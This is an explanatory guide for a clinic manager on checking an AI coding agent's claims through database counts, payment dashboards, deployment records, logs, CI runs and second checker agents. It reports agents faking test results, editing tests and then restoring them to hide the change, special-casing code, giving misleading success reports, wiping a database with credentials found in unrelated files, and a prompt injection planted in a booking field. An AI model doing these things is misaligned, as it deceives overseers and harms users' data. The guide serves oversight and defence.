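Trying the app yourself is also unlikely to reveal some faults. One of the two people who tested the school-trips app, a computer engineer, examined its database structure. He found that the agent had set it up so that deleting a county would also delete its schools, their classes and all the trips those classes had made. Nobody had asked for this, and the agent had not mentioned it. Similarly, removing a doctor who leaves the clinic might delete that doctor's past appointments from the clinic's app. The manager can test for this in the preview by deleting an invented doctor who has past appointments and checking whether the appointments are still there.

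### Whether testing uses up the time saved

A manager who uses an agent to save time may object to spending that time on testing. The school-trips app gives this objection some force. Mancas and Mancas spent more than 56 hours testing it and writing up faults, while the agent worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes. The person who did about 80% of this testing and writing was not a developer, but *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) reports that she had taken an online course on Google's AI and built more than 20 small projects during it.

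Those 56 hours are not a good estimate for the clinic. The app had nine linked tables and many forms and reports, and the testers went through all of them, along with its database commands and backup files. The early rounds became shorter, from more than 24 hours to 8 and then 4, because after the first full test they checked only the faults they had reported and whatever the agent had added. They then spent more than 20 hours retesting everything and found no new faults. Comparing testing time with the agent's working time is also misleading. The useful comparison is with the time it would take to get the same app another way, including the time to test it if a person wrote it.

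Still, the objection is partly right, because agents have made code much faster to write without making it equally fast to check. Weber and colleagues finished the first version of the exam-grading app in three working days. Weber was its developer, its user and an expert in grading, so she could judge each result without waiting for anyone else, but evaluation still limited the project's speed.

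The manager can save time by running the longer tests only when the risk is higher. The six-step routine might take 15 minutes, which is reasonable whenever the booking code changes. Thirty bookings at two minutes each take an hour, so she might do those only before the launch and after major changes. The 299 test bookings needed to find a fault that affects 1% of bookings would take about ten hours, which is too much to do by hand.

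She can also have the agent do the repetitive part while she chooses the inputs. Once the work is finished, she writes a list of thirty names and times, has the agent make the bookings, and then checks for them on her own phone. If she doesn't have time even for the short routine, the clinic should keep taking appointments by telephone until she does.

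## Database queries and records held by other services

The manager can't tell from using the app where it stores a booking. She has to look in the database, which most app-building platforms let her do without reading code.

### Reading a table and a count

A table works much like a spreadsheet, with one record in each row and one detail about it in each column. The end of the clinic's appointments table might look like this:

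| id | patient | doctor | starts_at | status | created_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | Hanna Brandt | Lindqvist | 2026-12-10 09:00 | confirmed | 2026-12-04 16:12 |
| 230 | Samuel Osei | Marchetti | 2026-12-11 10:30 | canceled | 2026-12-04 17:45 |
| 231 | Ruth Adler | Lindqvist | 2026-12-14 15:20 | confirmed | 2026-12-05 08:03 |

To learn how many rows there are, somebody runs a counting query in SQL, the language that most databases use:

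`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM appointments;`

SELECT reads data, COUNT(*) counts the rows, and FROM specifies the table. The result is a single number, here 212. It differs from the last id because databases don't normally reuse a deleted row's id.

The 212 rows include canceled appointments. If the query ended with `WHERE status = 'confirmed'`, it might return 197, which would also be a correct count. The manager therefore needs to see the query as well as the number.

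### Chat, transcript or dashboard

A number the agent types into the chat, such as "212", is only the agent's claim. If the transcript shows the query and its result, the number probably came from a real database, though perhaps not the right one. However, a script that merely prints "212" also leaves a genuine entry in the transcript.

The manager's best option is to log in to the database provider's dashboard and open the table herself. The steps below come from Replit's *Development and production databases*, Netlify's *View and edit data*, and the documentation for Lovable and for Bolt, another service that builds apps from a chat.

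| Service | Where to find the table | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Database tool, then Production, then My Data | It opens in read-only mode, so browsing is safe |
| Lovable | More, then Database | Double-clicking a value edits the live data, and new rows appear only after a refresh |
| Bolt | The database icon at the top of the project | People with the Viewer role can look but can't change anything |
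| Netlify | Database in the sidebar, then View/edit next to a branch | A preview can have its own branch of the database, so she has to choose production |

The dashboard shows her what the table contains, but not how each row got there.

### How a true query misleads

In *Supabase dual-DB gotcha*, Jakub describes adding records through Lovable's chat. The chat reported success, but the list in his public app stayed empty. He spent two hours looking for the fault before he found the records in the test database, which the public app didn't use.

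Lovable retired the separate test database on October 23, 2026, which removed this problem but created another. Every project on its built-in backend now runs on a single database. Drafts, which let a builder try out changes before publishing, use that database too, so any patient records the agent invents for a test can end up among the real ones.

Replit keeps two databases, and its agent can confuse them. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent kept treating them as one, although the user had documented the difference in every way available. An agent could also quote misleading evidence in good faith, because the REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT setting may read "production" in the workspace where the agent builds the app, even though that workspace uses the development database.

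The manager can avoid these arguments by looking in the production table for a booking she has just made in the public app. If the booking isn't there, the app may be using another company's database, because Replit's Database tool lists only databases that Replit manages.

**A query's filter can hide failures.** Suppose the manager asks whether confirmation emails are going out, and the agent counts the rows where the email status is "sent" and truthfully reports 190. She should ask for the number of rows with each status, including blank. If the answer is 190 sent, 15 failed and 7 blank, the counts add up to the total of 212 rows and she can see the problem. If the counts don't add up to the total, the answer is missing some rows.

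Dashboard filters have the same effect. A file exported from Lovable contains only the rows that match the current filters, and Bolt displays at most 100 rows of query results at a time.

**Rows that the agent inserted.** Replit's agent can leave real rows in the database when it enters mock data to test an app. These rows at least show that the form worked once. An agent can also write a row directly to the table without opening the booking page, and that row is no evidence that the page works. Lemkin's database contained thousands of invented people, so a row count would have looked normal.

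The count would still be 212 if every row had a blank patient name or the same doctor, so the manager should also read a few of the newest rows.

### From 212 to 213

The manager needs an exact count to check that bookings are saved, and the figure next to a table's name may not be exact. Lovable calls its row counts approximate, and Glide, another app builder, says the number beside a large table can include recently deleted rows. She can run the counting query above, or export the whole table without filters and count the rows in a spreadsheet, leaving out the header.

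1. While the agent is idle, she opens the production table, clears any filters and writes down the count, 212.
2. She opens the public booking page and books Dr. Lindqvist for Thursday at 14:40 under a name she has only just thought of, Casimir Vandersloot.
3. She refreshes the table, counts again and searches for "Vandersloot".

The table should now hold 213 rows, one of them with that name and the right doctor, date and time. Other results suggest other explanations:

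| Count | Casimir's row | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | Present, but the time is wrong | A time zone difference, or the wrong appointment | Compare it with the receptionist's list |
| 213 | Present, but the name or doctor is wrong | Hardcoded values, or details saved in the wrong columns | Send the work back |
| 213 | Missing | Another patient's booking arrived and hers was lost | Read the newest row, then try again |
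| 212 | Missing | The app didn't save it, saved it elsewhere, or the view is out of date | Refresh, wait a minute, then look in the preview's database |
| 212 | Present | The app saved it, and another row disappeared | Ask whether a patient has just canceled |
| 214 | Present once | Another patient booked at the same moment, or something added a stray row | Read the other new row |
| 214 | Present twice | The app saved one booking twice | Send the work back |

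A time that looks wrong in a database may be correct. Many databases store times in universal time, so 14:40 at a clinic one hour ahead of it would appear as 13:40. That is fine as long as patients and the receptionist see 14:40.

Other patients' bookings will sometimes change the count during the check. If the clinic gets forty online bookings a week, spread evenly over fifty hours, one arrives every 75 minutes, so the chance of one arriving during a two-minute check is about 3%. If the result is 214, she should read the extra row before rejecting the work. The row's creation time and the patient's name will usually explain it, and if they don't, the receptionist can phone the patient.

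The search for the name is the main check. The count can also help her notice stray or missing rows that she wouldn't think to search for, although it becomes less useful as the clinic gets busier.

If the agent runs the second count instead, an answer of 212 doesn't prove that the booking failed, because Replit's agent reads a copy of the production database that can lag a moment behind the original.

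Afterwards, she should cancel Casimir's appointment in the app rather than delete its row in the dashboard, because deleting a row in Lovable can't be undone. The count will return to 212 if the app deletes canceled appointments, or stay at 213 if it only marks them as canceled. Either is acceptable if the time becomes free again.

### Emails, payments and published versions

The same booking should produce a confirmation email. If it arrives in the manager's inbox with the right name, doctor and time, she has a record from outside the app. She should book with a personal email address rather than the clinic's, because Lovable can email every form submission to an address the builder chooses. A message in the clinic's inbox may therefore be a notice to staff, while patients receive nothing. One email confirms delivery to only one address, but she can easily make a second booking with an address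 from another email company.

Suppose the clinic later takes deposits through Stripe, a payment company. Stripe has a live mode, which moves real money, and test environments called sandboxes, which don't. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a successful sandbox payment appears in the dashboard as "Succeeded", so a screenshot of that word doesn't show that the clinic has been paid. The app's mode depends on the keys in its settings, which are long passwords that identify the account, so switching the dashboard to live mode doesn't switch the app. Stripe's *API keys* explains that a key's prefix shows its mode, such as "pk_test_" or "pk_live_".

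The manager can try a deposit in the sandbox with one of Stripe's test card numbers and then look for it in her own dashboard. The deposit may be missing even if the agent's test was genuine, because a coding agent can create an anonymous sandbox without registering an account, according to Stripe's *Sandboxes*. If it is missing, she should ask the agent to repeat the test in a sandbox that belongs to the clinic. She should check the list of payments instead of the search box, which can lag behind. A missing receipt proves little, since Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default.

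To finish the job, she can watch for the first genuine deposit in the live dashboard, check the amount, and later look for the money in the clinic's bank account. She can't run the test by paying with her own card, because Stripe's terms prohibit tests in live mode with real card details.

The company that hosts the app also keeps a list of deployments, the versions it has published. Vercel's *Managing Deployments* describes how to filter this list by environment and status, and GitHub's deployment history links each entry to the commit that was deployed. The manager can compare the commit of the latest successful production entry with the one in the agent's report. This comparison would have shown that the "deployed and healthy" claim was about an older commit. In 12 of the 339 unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent had credited real work or results to the wrong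 version.

Vercel lets users redeploy an old version, which puts old code at the top of the deployment list, so a recent date there doesn't prove that the new code is live. The list also shows only what Vercel published, not whether it works.

### Keeping the agent's hands off the record

These records are independent only while the agent lacks the credentials, such as passwords and keys, to write to them. The app itself needs credentials to save bookings in the database and send confirmations through the mail service, and an agent that can read the app's settings may be able to use both. It could then add the row and send the email without using the booking page, so the manager makes the booking herself, under a new name, while the agent is idle.

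An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent in the PocketOS case ran into a login problem during a routine task, searched unrelated files and found a key with full access. Anyone with a suitable Vercel key can delete entries from the host's list of deployments, and Vercel offers a plugin that lets coding agents manage deployments. If the agent has such a key, a list with no failed deployments is weak evidence that none failed.

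Mercer, in *AI Coding Agent Says Tests Pass*, recommends checking outside services with a fresh read-only query and keeping keys out of the prompt. How much the manager has to set up depends on the service:

- **Replit.** The agent's access to production is already read-only, so she doesn't need to set anything up. She should not save the production connection string, the address and password for that database, in the project's Secrets page. Replit warns that the agent can read it there.
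- **Supabase.** This company hosts databases for many AI-built apps. An agent connects to them through a web address, and adding `read_only=true` to that address blocks changes through that connection. Adding `project_ref=` and the project's identifier confines the agent to one project. Supabase recommends both settings by default.
- **Stripe.** The manager can create a restricted key and mark it as belonging to an agent. Stripe then requires a person to approve sensitive actions, such as refunds and payouts.
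- **Lovable.** A builder can ask the agent in the chat to add rows to a table, and the public app uses the same database. The table is therefore not an independent record, and she has to rely on her own test booking and her inbox.

Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks. A patient, or somebody posing as one, could type an instruction to the agent into the "reason for visit" box. If the agent later reads that row, it may follow the instruction and copy other patients' details somewhere they don't belong. Supabase describes a similar attack through a customer support ticket and says its own safeguards against it are "not foolproof". It advises against connecting an agent to production, and recommends read-only mode for anyone who must. It also suggests separate projects for development and production. Because a clinic's tables contain health information, it is safest to let the agent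 work with invented patient records while the manager looks at the real table herself.

### Queries that change data

An agent may give the manager a query to paste into the dashboard. She should look for commands that change data or table structure: INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, DROP, TRUNCATE and ALTER. A query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, although it can call a stored function that makes changes. If she doesn't recognize everything in a query, she shouldn't run it on the production database. The filters in the table view can answer most of her questions without SQL.

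Platforms differ in how well they protect her from a mistake. Lovable asks for confirmation before running a destructive statement, while Bolt warns that its query box accepts any statement, including ones that delete data. On Replit, she can leave the Enable Editing switch off when she looks at the production database.

Sometimes the clinic will need a change to live data, for example to remove leftover test patients. The agent might propose this:

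`DELETE FROM appointments WHERE patient = 'Test Patient';`

The part after WHERE limits the deletion. Without it, the same command would empty the table. Before anyone runs it, the manager should export the table and then run a version that only reads:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE patient = 'Test Patient';`

This lists the rows that the deletion would remove. If she expects three and sees forty, she has found the mistake before any appointments are deleted.

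## Logs, command output and test runs

Besides database queries, an agent runs commands that start the app, send it a trial booking or run its tests. Most of these commands print text, which programmers often accept as evidence. The clinic's manager will find pieces of this text in many of her agent's reports, and she can judge much of it without reading code once she knows how it reached her.

### Typed, captured and stored output

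Suppose the agent's report includes the line `14 passed in 3.21s`. It could have got there in three ways.

| Route | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent types it | The model writes the line as part of its report | No test ran, or the line describes an earlier run |
| A tool captures it | A program runs the tests and saves what they print | The agent picks an unsuitable command, or edits the saved file afterwards |
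| An outside service stores it | Another company's machine runs the tests and keeps the output | The agent changes the tests, or the instructions the service follows |

In a chat window, a line of output looks the same whether it came from a command that ran or the model wrote it itself, because a model can put the gray box and typewriter font of command output around any text.

Agents sometimes report that tests passed before running them. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 forty programming tasks and required a written report with each. In five of them, the agent's first command created both the code and a report stating that the tests passed, although it hadn't run any. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before it finished. If a session like that stopped before the correction, perhaps because the manager's credit ran out, the false report would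 remain in the project folder.

The company that hosts the clinic's app usually stores whatever the app writes to its log, and the manager can open that log with her own login. The stored copy shows what the app wrote and when, but the agent decided what the app would write. A line such as `11:20:14 confirmation email sent` may come from code that prints those words before it tries to send anything. A log without errors can also mean that the code discards errors instead of recording them. The manager can test this in the preview by making a booking with an email address that can't exist, such as one ending in ".invalid". If the log still lists the email as sent and never records a failure, "sent" means at most that the app handed the message over for delivery.

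### Showboat, a tool that captures output

Willison built Showboat so that agents could demonstrate their work with fewer opportunities to cheat. The agent uses it to assemble a document, one section at a time. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, describes these commands:

1. `init` creates the document with a title and the time.
2. `note` adds a comment in the agent's own words.
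3. `exec` runs a command, then adds the command and its output to the document.
4. `image` runs a command that produces a picture and puts the picture in the document.
5. `verify` runs the commands again and checks whether the output has changed.

The manager doesn't have to learn any of this, because she can tell the agent to read Showboat's help text and then use the tool to demonstrate the feature it just built. For the clinic, the document might contain a note about booking the same appointment twice, the two commands that do it, and the app's response to each.

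Showboat's help text calls such a document "reproducible proof of work". That description fits the output that `exec` captures, but not the notes, which deserve no more trust than the agent's report. The agent can also use the `pop` command to remove the latest section if something goes wrong, so a finished document may leave out failed attempts.

The main weakness is that the document is an ordinary text file, which agents can edit directly. Willison has seen them do this instead of going through Showboat, and he warns that the output in the document may then not reflect what happened. If an agent changed "2 failed" to "0 failed", running `verify` would reveal the difference. But unedited output can also differ between runs, for example when it includes the time or a new appointment number, and running the document again would repeat any bookings in it. Willison is "not entirely convinced"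 by the design of `verify`.

According to his later posts about the tool, Willison has since added a way to send each section to another server as the agent creates it. Editing the local file should then not change the server's copy, unless the agent can write to that server by other means. The agent still chooses which commands to demonstrate.

### Whether an agent can fake a command's output

*Don’t ask if it works. Ask for proof*, a blog post by the company Charlie Labs, ranks command output as the strongest kind of proof. It argues that a model can invent an explanation but "can't fake a terminal output from a command it actually ran".

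When a command runs, the computer produces the output and the model only receives it. But the builder usually reads a copy, which the agent may have shortened, retyped or edited, as happened with Showboat. The agent may also have written the program that produced the output, like the script that merely prints "212". Even the stored record is safe only if the agent can't access it, and agents under test have falsified records meant for graders. Ghosh therefore advises against judging agents by anything they control, including logs they write and tests that run in their own workspace.

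Charlie Labs concedes part of this in its post, saying that when an agent writes a new test for its own work, the same blind spot can affect both. Its advice is still good. It suggests asking the agent to cause the problem the builder is worried about and show the result. Instead of asking whether bookings are safe if the mail service breaks, the manager could write, "In the preview, make the mail service fail, book an appointment, and show me the new row and the message the patient sees."

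### True output under a false claim

In four of the cases from Yang and colleagues described earlier, real output came with a false claim. In each case, one more piece of information would have shown that the claim was false.

| What the output established | What the agent reported | What would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A tool had checked 236 files | "All clean" | The lines of output that the agent had filtered out |
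| 225 tests had passed | "Done" | The page of the pull request that was waiting for the work |
| A plugin had started with a mock client | It should start normally | A start with the real program |
| The public app was healthy | "Deployed and healthy", after a fix | The commit identifier in the health check, which was an older one |

The second case shows that the check may take little technical knowledge. The developer noticed that the pull request's page still listed conflicts, which the finished work should have removed. The 225 passes were real, so rerunning the tests would not have revealed that the work had gone to the wrong place.

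Tests can also pass because they leave out the case that fails. In another task from the same collection, an agent had to add the same indexes (lists that speed up searches) to new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported, "All tasks complete." But the code skipped partly converted tables, so those would never get their missing indexes. The clinic's tests would have a similar gap if the agent tried logins only with newly registered patients and the login failed for everyone who had registered before the update.

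### What an automated test does

Programmers call a test's comparison between the actual and the expected result an assertion. The double-booking test mentioned earlier might look like this:

```
def test_same_slot_cannot_be_booked_twice():
    book("Lindqvist", "Thursday 11:20", "Petra")
    result = book("Lindqvist", "Thursday 11:20", "Otto")
    assert result == "refused"
```

The last line is the assertion. If the app accepts Otto's booking, the test fails. A test runner is a program that runs every test in the project and prints a summary.

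A pass means only that no assertion failed. That can happen in several ways without the feature working:

| How the pass becomes empty | What it might look like in the clinic's app |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the test | The expected result changes from "refused" to "accepted" |
| The agent skips the test | A marker tells the test runner to leave it out |
| The test is too weak | It checks only that the app gave some answer |
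| The agent writes the test to match the code | It sees that the app accepts both bookings and makes "accepted" the expected result |
| The agent fits the code to the test | The app refuses a second booking only for Dr. Lindqvist on Thursday at 11:20 |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogs such shortcuts, also counts changing sample data or saved copies of the right answer as tampering. An agent can therefore change what a test accepts without editing the test file.

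Weak tests are harder to spot than skipped ones because they run normally. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tasks for coding agents, asked GPT-5.4 to test the part of a document program that processes incoming mail. The agent's test used a mailbox with two messages, both already marked as read, and checked that the program processed nothing and left both messages there. The researchers then replaced the mail function with one that does nothing, and the test still passed. A better test starts with unread messages and checks that the program marks them as read. Similarly, a test that checks that invalid bookings add no rows would pass in a clinic app that can't save any bookings.

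The number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared the tests that Codex, Claude Code and Cursor wrote for software projects after the human-written tests were removed. Claude Code wrote roughly five times as many tests as Codex but covered about the same amount of code. Claude Code and Cursor also had higher rates than Codex of vacuous tests, which still pass when a dummy replaces the real code.

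People make this mistake too, and it can develop after the test is written. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes a test that compared a table made by a program with one written by hand. When the developers deleted the handwritten table, the test began comparing the program's table with itself, so none of its 49 assertions could fail. The developers replaced them with expected values that a person had written out. The clinic's manager can supply values like these without writing code. She might list ten bookings, say which ones the app should accept, and have the agent turn the list into tests.

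### ImpossibleBench and newer measurements

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures test tampering. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a form of cheating.

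GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of the matching set of short programming puzzles. In another set of project tasks, where the tests also contradicted each other, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, although the instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detected the exact test. Newer models have replaced all of these models, but the method is still in use.

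Two studies from autumn 2026 applied it to newer models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the instructions. Ghosh used puzzles from ImpossibleBench.

| Study | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
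| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Ozer and Nti | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 240 |
| Ozer and Nti | GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) |
| Ozer and Nti | Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Ozer and Nti | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Ozer and Nti | Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Ozer and Nti | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) |

Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study but cheated in more than a fifth of its runs in Ghosh's. The tasks were different, but the instructions probably explain part of the gap. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the written specification and leave the test file alone, while Ghosh's setup allowed changes to the tests. Small changes in wording had large effects in both studies. When Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", the number of times Sonnet cheated on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 1. Adding "This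 session is recorded" instead reduced it to 6. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority, and that they should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs.

The manager can put this in her own words: "If a test contradicts my request, follow my request, leave the test failing and tell me about it." She should also be careful about how she complains. Telling GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek agents that they had failed repeatedly and drawn criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% in an analysis that Ozer and Nti had not planned.

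Few of these agents left an edited test file behind. In Ozer and Nti's study, Qwen left one in 18 runs and DeepSeek in 9, while the other models fitted their code to the test instead. In Ghosh's main study, no cheating run ended with an edited test. However, in three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited the test to make it pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next command, so the final files contained no trace of the edit.

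The reports were often accurate but misleading. GPT-5.6 wrote that "all five tests pass", which was true only because it had altered the code to make them pass. Only 27% of the cheating runs by GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict. Ghosh found that asking directly helped. When asked to write a final report covering what it had changed, why, and "anything they should know", the agent described the special case in all 55 cheating runs. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 cheating runs. The result covers only Claude models, but the request is easy for a manager to make.

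These percentages don't apply directly to the clinic's app, because they describe what agents do when honest work can't pass, which should be uncommon in an ordinary project. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *CheatBench* that an agent may assume a contradictory test is a mistake and openly fix it, which is hardly cheating. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) looked for tampering in more ordinary work by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, mostly because the task asked for new tests. They removed 101 assertion lines from existing tests but added no skip markers, and their versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

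*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that, across five sets of tasks, reward hacking (attempts to score well without doing the intended work) generally rose with successive models, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of its recent models.

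### Making a test result worth trusting

If a receptionist reports that the app accepts double bookings, the agent should write a test that reproduces the fault and show the manager that it fails before repairing anything. Anthropic advises users to confirm that the test fails for the expected reason. A test can also fail because of a misspelled name, and correcting the spelling would then look like a repair. The manager should therefore ask for the failure message, which should mention that the app accepted a second booking.

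Agents often work in the opposite order. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 sets of changes that included tests:

| When the agent wrote the tests that it kept | Share |
|---|---|
| All of them after the last necessary change to the code | 52.0% |
| In the same step as that change, with none earlier | 31.3% |
| At least one before it | 16.7% |

Models that more often wrote tests before code, a practice called test-driven development (TDD), were also more likely to have run a test that failed and later passed. Programmers call this sequence "red/green", after the colors many test runners use, and Willison finds that current models understand the short instruction "use red/green TDD".

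If a feature already works, the agent can break its code on purpose. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls this a falsification test and describes it as especially important when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the result. The manager might ask the agent to switch off the rule against double bookings, run the tests, tell her which ones failed, and switch the rule back on. The agent should do this in a separate copy of the project, one break at a time, because breaks made in the same copy can interfere with each other.

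Once the test has failed for the right reason, the agent should commit it and not change it afterward. Anthropic suggests using a hook to block changes to test files during a repair, or rejecting any repair that changes a test. The ImpossibleBench experiments support this. Agents that could read the tests but not change them could no longer cheat by editing them, and they did honest work about as well as before. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but also made the agents worse at tasks they could have solved honestly.

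A new feature needs new tests, and a complete ban on changing test files would stop the agent from writing them. The manager can let the agent add tests but require it to ask before changing existing ones.

A test that existed before the repair and that the agent couldn't rewrite is good evidence about the case it checks. Anthropic goes too far in calling it proof that the bug is gone. All 55 cheating solutions in Ghosh's main study used code that handled one case specially to pass an unaltered test. The manager still needs to try a few bookings of her own to check other cases.

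Next, the tests should run somewhere other than the agent's machine. Continuous integration, or CI, is a service that does this whenever the code changes. GitHub Actions is a common one, and a run usually goes like this:

1. The agent sends a commit to GitHub.
2. The service starts a fresh machine and downloads that commit.
3. The machine follows a settings file in the project, which tells it to install what the app needs and run the tests.
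4. The service stores the output and puts a pass or fail mark beside the commit.

With CI, the agent doesn't retype the results. Temporary changes also have no effect, because CI runs the tests in the commit. If an agent weakened a test, ran it and restored it, as Sonnet did, CI would run the restored version.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported submitting a fix for a program that wouldn't build on Windows. After several more attempts, the user wrote that the build was "still failing in CI." The user could rely on the CI service's record, which contradicted the agent's account.

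Anthropic says test results can be found in the output Claude pastes into its report after running the tests, or in the check on the pull request's page. The manager should prefer the check, since pasted output has passed through the model. She can have the agent set up CI and then test whether it can fail. Charlie Labs suggests asking the agent to submit a test that is certain to fail, in a separate copy of the project, and show the result. If CI passes that commit, its results on other commits aren't evidence either.

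Somebody else should repeat the run. The service's "re-run" button runs the same tests under the same instructions, which may reveal a fault that comes and goes but not a weak test. A person who knows some programming can download the same commit, run the tests on another computer, and try something the agent didn't plan for. One user in the collection by Yang and colleagues rebuilt an app after a reported fix, opened it with new data, and found it "broken still". The clinic could hire a programmer for an hour before launch. The agent should give that person the commit identifier, the exact command and the expected number of passes, so that any difference is easy to see. A second AI agent can also do some of this work.

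### What to read on a CI page

The page for a CI run contains a lot of text, but the manager needs only a few items from it.

| Item | What she checks |
|---|---|
| Pass mark | The run has finished and passed, and the test step itself ran |
| Commit identifier | It matches the commit in the agent's report and the one her host has published |
| Numbers passed, failed and skipped | The total hasn't fallen since the last run, and she knows why any tests were skipped |
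| List of changed files | It contains no existing test files or CI settings files that she didn't expect |

The identifier is a long string of letters and digits, and most pages show only the first seven or so. A change may get a new identifier when it is merged into the main code, so she should look for a run on the commit that the clinic publishes.

The counts are easiest to judge against the previous run. Suppose 44 tests passed last week and the agent says it has added two:

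| New summary | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 46 passed | All the old tests and both new ones ran |
| 44 passed, 2 skipped | Two tests did not run, and they may be the ones that would have failed |
| 44 passed | The new tests are missing, or two old ones have disappeared |
| 0 passed | The test runner found nothing to run, which some runners treat as a success |

GitHub lists the changed files in the "Files changed" tab of a pull request. Test files usually have "test" or "spec" in their names, and the settings for GitHub Actions are in the `.github/workflows` folder. Even if the manager doesn't understand the changes inside these files, she can ask the agent why each one changed, and ask a programmer to look at any change to an existing test, an expected answer or the CI settings.

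### What an agent with write access can still change

The CI service keeps its own record of each run, but much of what it runs comes from the project. An agent that can write to the project can usually change the following:

- **The tests and their expected answers.** CI will faithfully run a weakened test.
- **The settings file.** The agent can tell the service to run fewer tests, or to carry on after a failure.
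- **The app.** It can contain code that satisfies the tests and fails for real patients.
- **The marks beside a commit.** On GitHub, an account with write access can attach a pass mark without running anything. The manager should click the mark and make sure it leads to a run with test output.
- **Old runs.** An account with write access can delete them, so a history without failures is weaker evidence than it appears.

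A faulty settings file can also produce a false pass by accident. Every command returns a number, where zero means success, and the service bases its mark on that number. If one instruction contains two commands, the number may come from the second. Ghosh's own scoring program counted a failed test run as a pass for this reason, because the agent had successfully displayed a file straight afterwards.

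GitHub can require a particular person's approval before anyone merges changes to chosen files into the main code. The manager could ask a programmer to set this up for the existing tests and the workflow folder. The agent then needs its own account with limited rights, because it could switch the rule off from the manager's administrator account.

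## Having another agent or the platform check the work

The clinic's manager can read a row count or a pass mark, but a transcript of several hundred commands will mean little to her. Replit built its product for people like her, and its starting problem is how to build a coding agent for someone who can't evaluate the agent's technical decisions, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Replit's Michele Catasta. One answer is to have a second agent do the checking. It can read logs, query tables and click through the app while she does something else.

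But the second agent's verdict is also a report, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the first. It is most useful when the second agent is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes and supplies artifacts the manager can inspect herself.

### What makes a checker independent

The agent that built the booking page still has its own plans and claims of success in its context, which is all the text it works from. A new conversation starts without them. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends a fresh context for reviews because Claude then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote".

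The checker needs its own access to the app and the records. If it receives only the first agent's report, it can notice that the report contradicts itself, but not that the appointments table is empty.

**Criteria from the builder.** If the first agent also writes the criteria, the checker can miss that agent's misreading of a requirement. Suppose the first agent takes "patients can cancel online" to mean that patients can send the clinic a cancellation request. The checker will then confirm that requests arrive, even though the appointment stays in the calendar.

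A checker can meet all three conditions and still share the first agent's weaknesses, especially if both run on the same model. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of how Replit evaluates its agent, warns that a checker with similar abilities may fail in the same places as the agent it checks. Using another company's model may reduce this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Replit's testing agent

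Replit (2025) introduced its App Testing feature in September of that year as part of Agent 3, a version of its agent that could work for up to 200 minutes on its own. One target was the Potemkin interfaces described earlier. A test goes like this:

1. The main agent decides that enough has changed to justify a test, and writes a plan.
2. A separate testing agent follows the plan in a real browser, clicking and typing as a user would.
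3. The testing agent also reads the database and the logs, so it can notice a thank-you page that appears without a new row.
4. A summary returns to the main agent, which repairs any faults and carries on.
5. The builder can replay a recording of the session and jump between its sections.

The testing agent therefore has its own access and doesn't have to rely on the main agent's account of the work. Its criteria are the weak point, because they come from the agent whose work it is testing. Replit's *App Testing* advises builders who find gaps in the tests to describe the app in more detail and name the critical things users do. The manager could influence the criteria this way by writing, "Test that one patient can't open another patient's appointment."

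She should also make sure that a test took place. The main agent doesn't test after every message, and the feature is off in Replit's Free Mode and works only with certain kinds of web app. If the testing agent reaches a login it can't get past, it asks her to take over. After ten minutes without an answer, it continues as if she had pressed "Skip", which can end the test. A manager who was with a patient might come back to a positive summary even though nobody had checked the pages behind the login.

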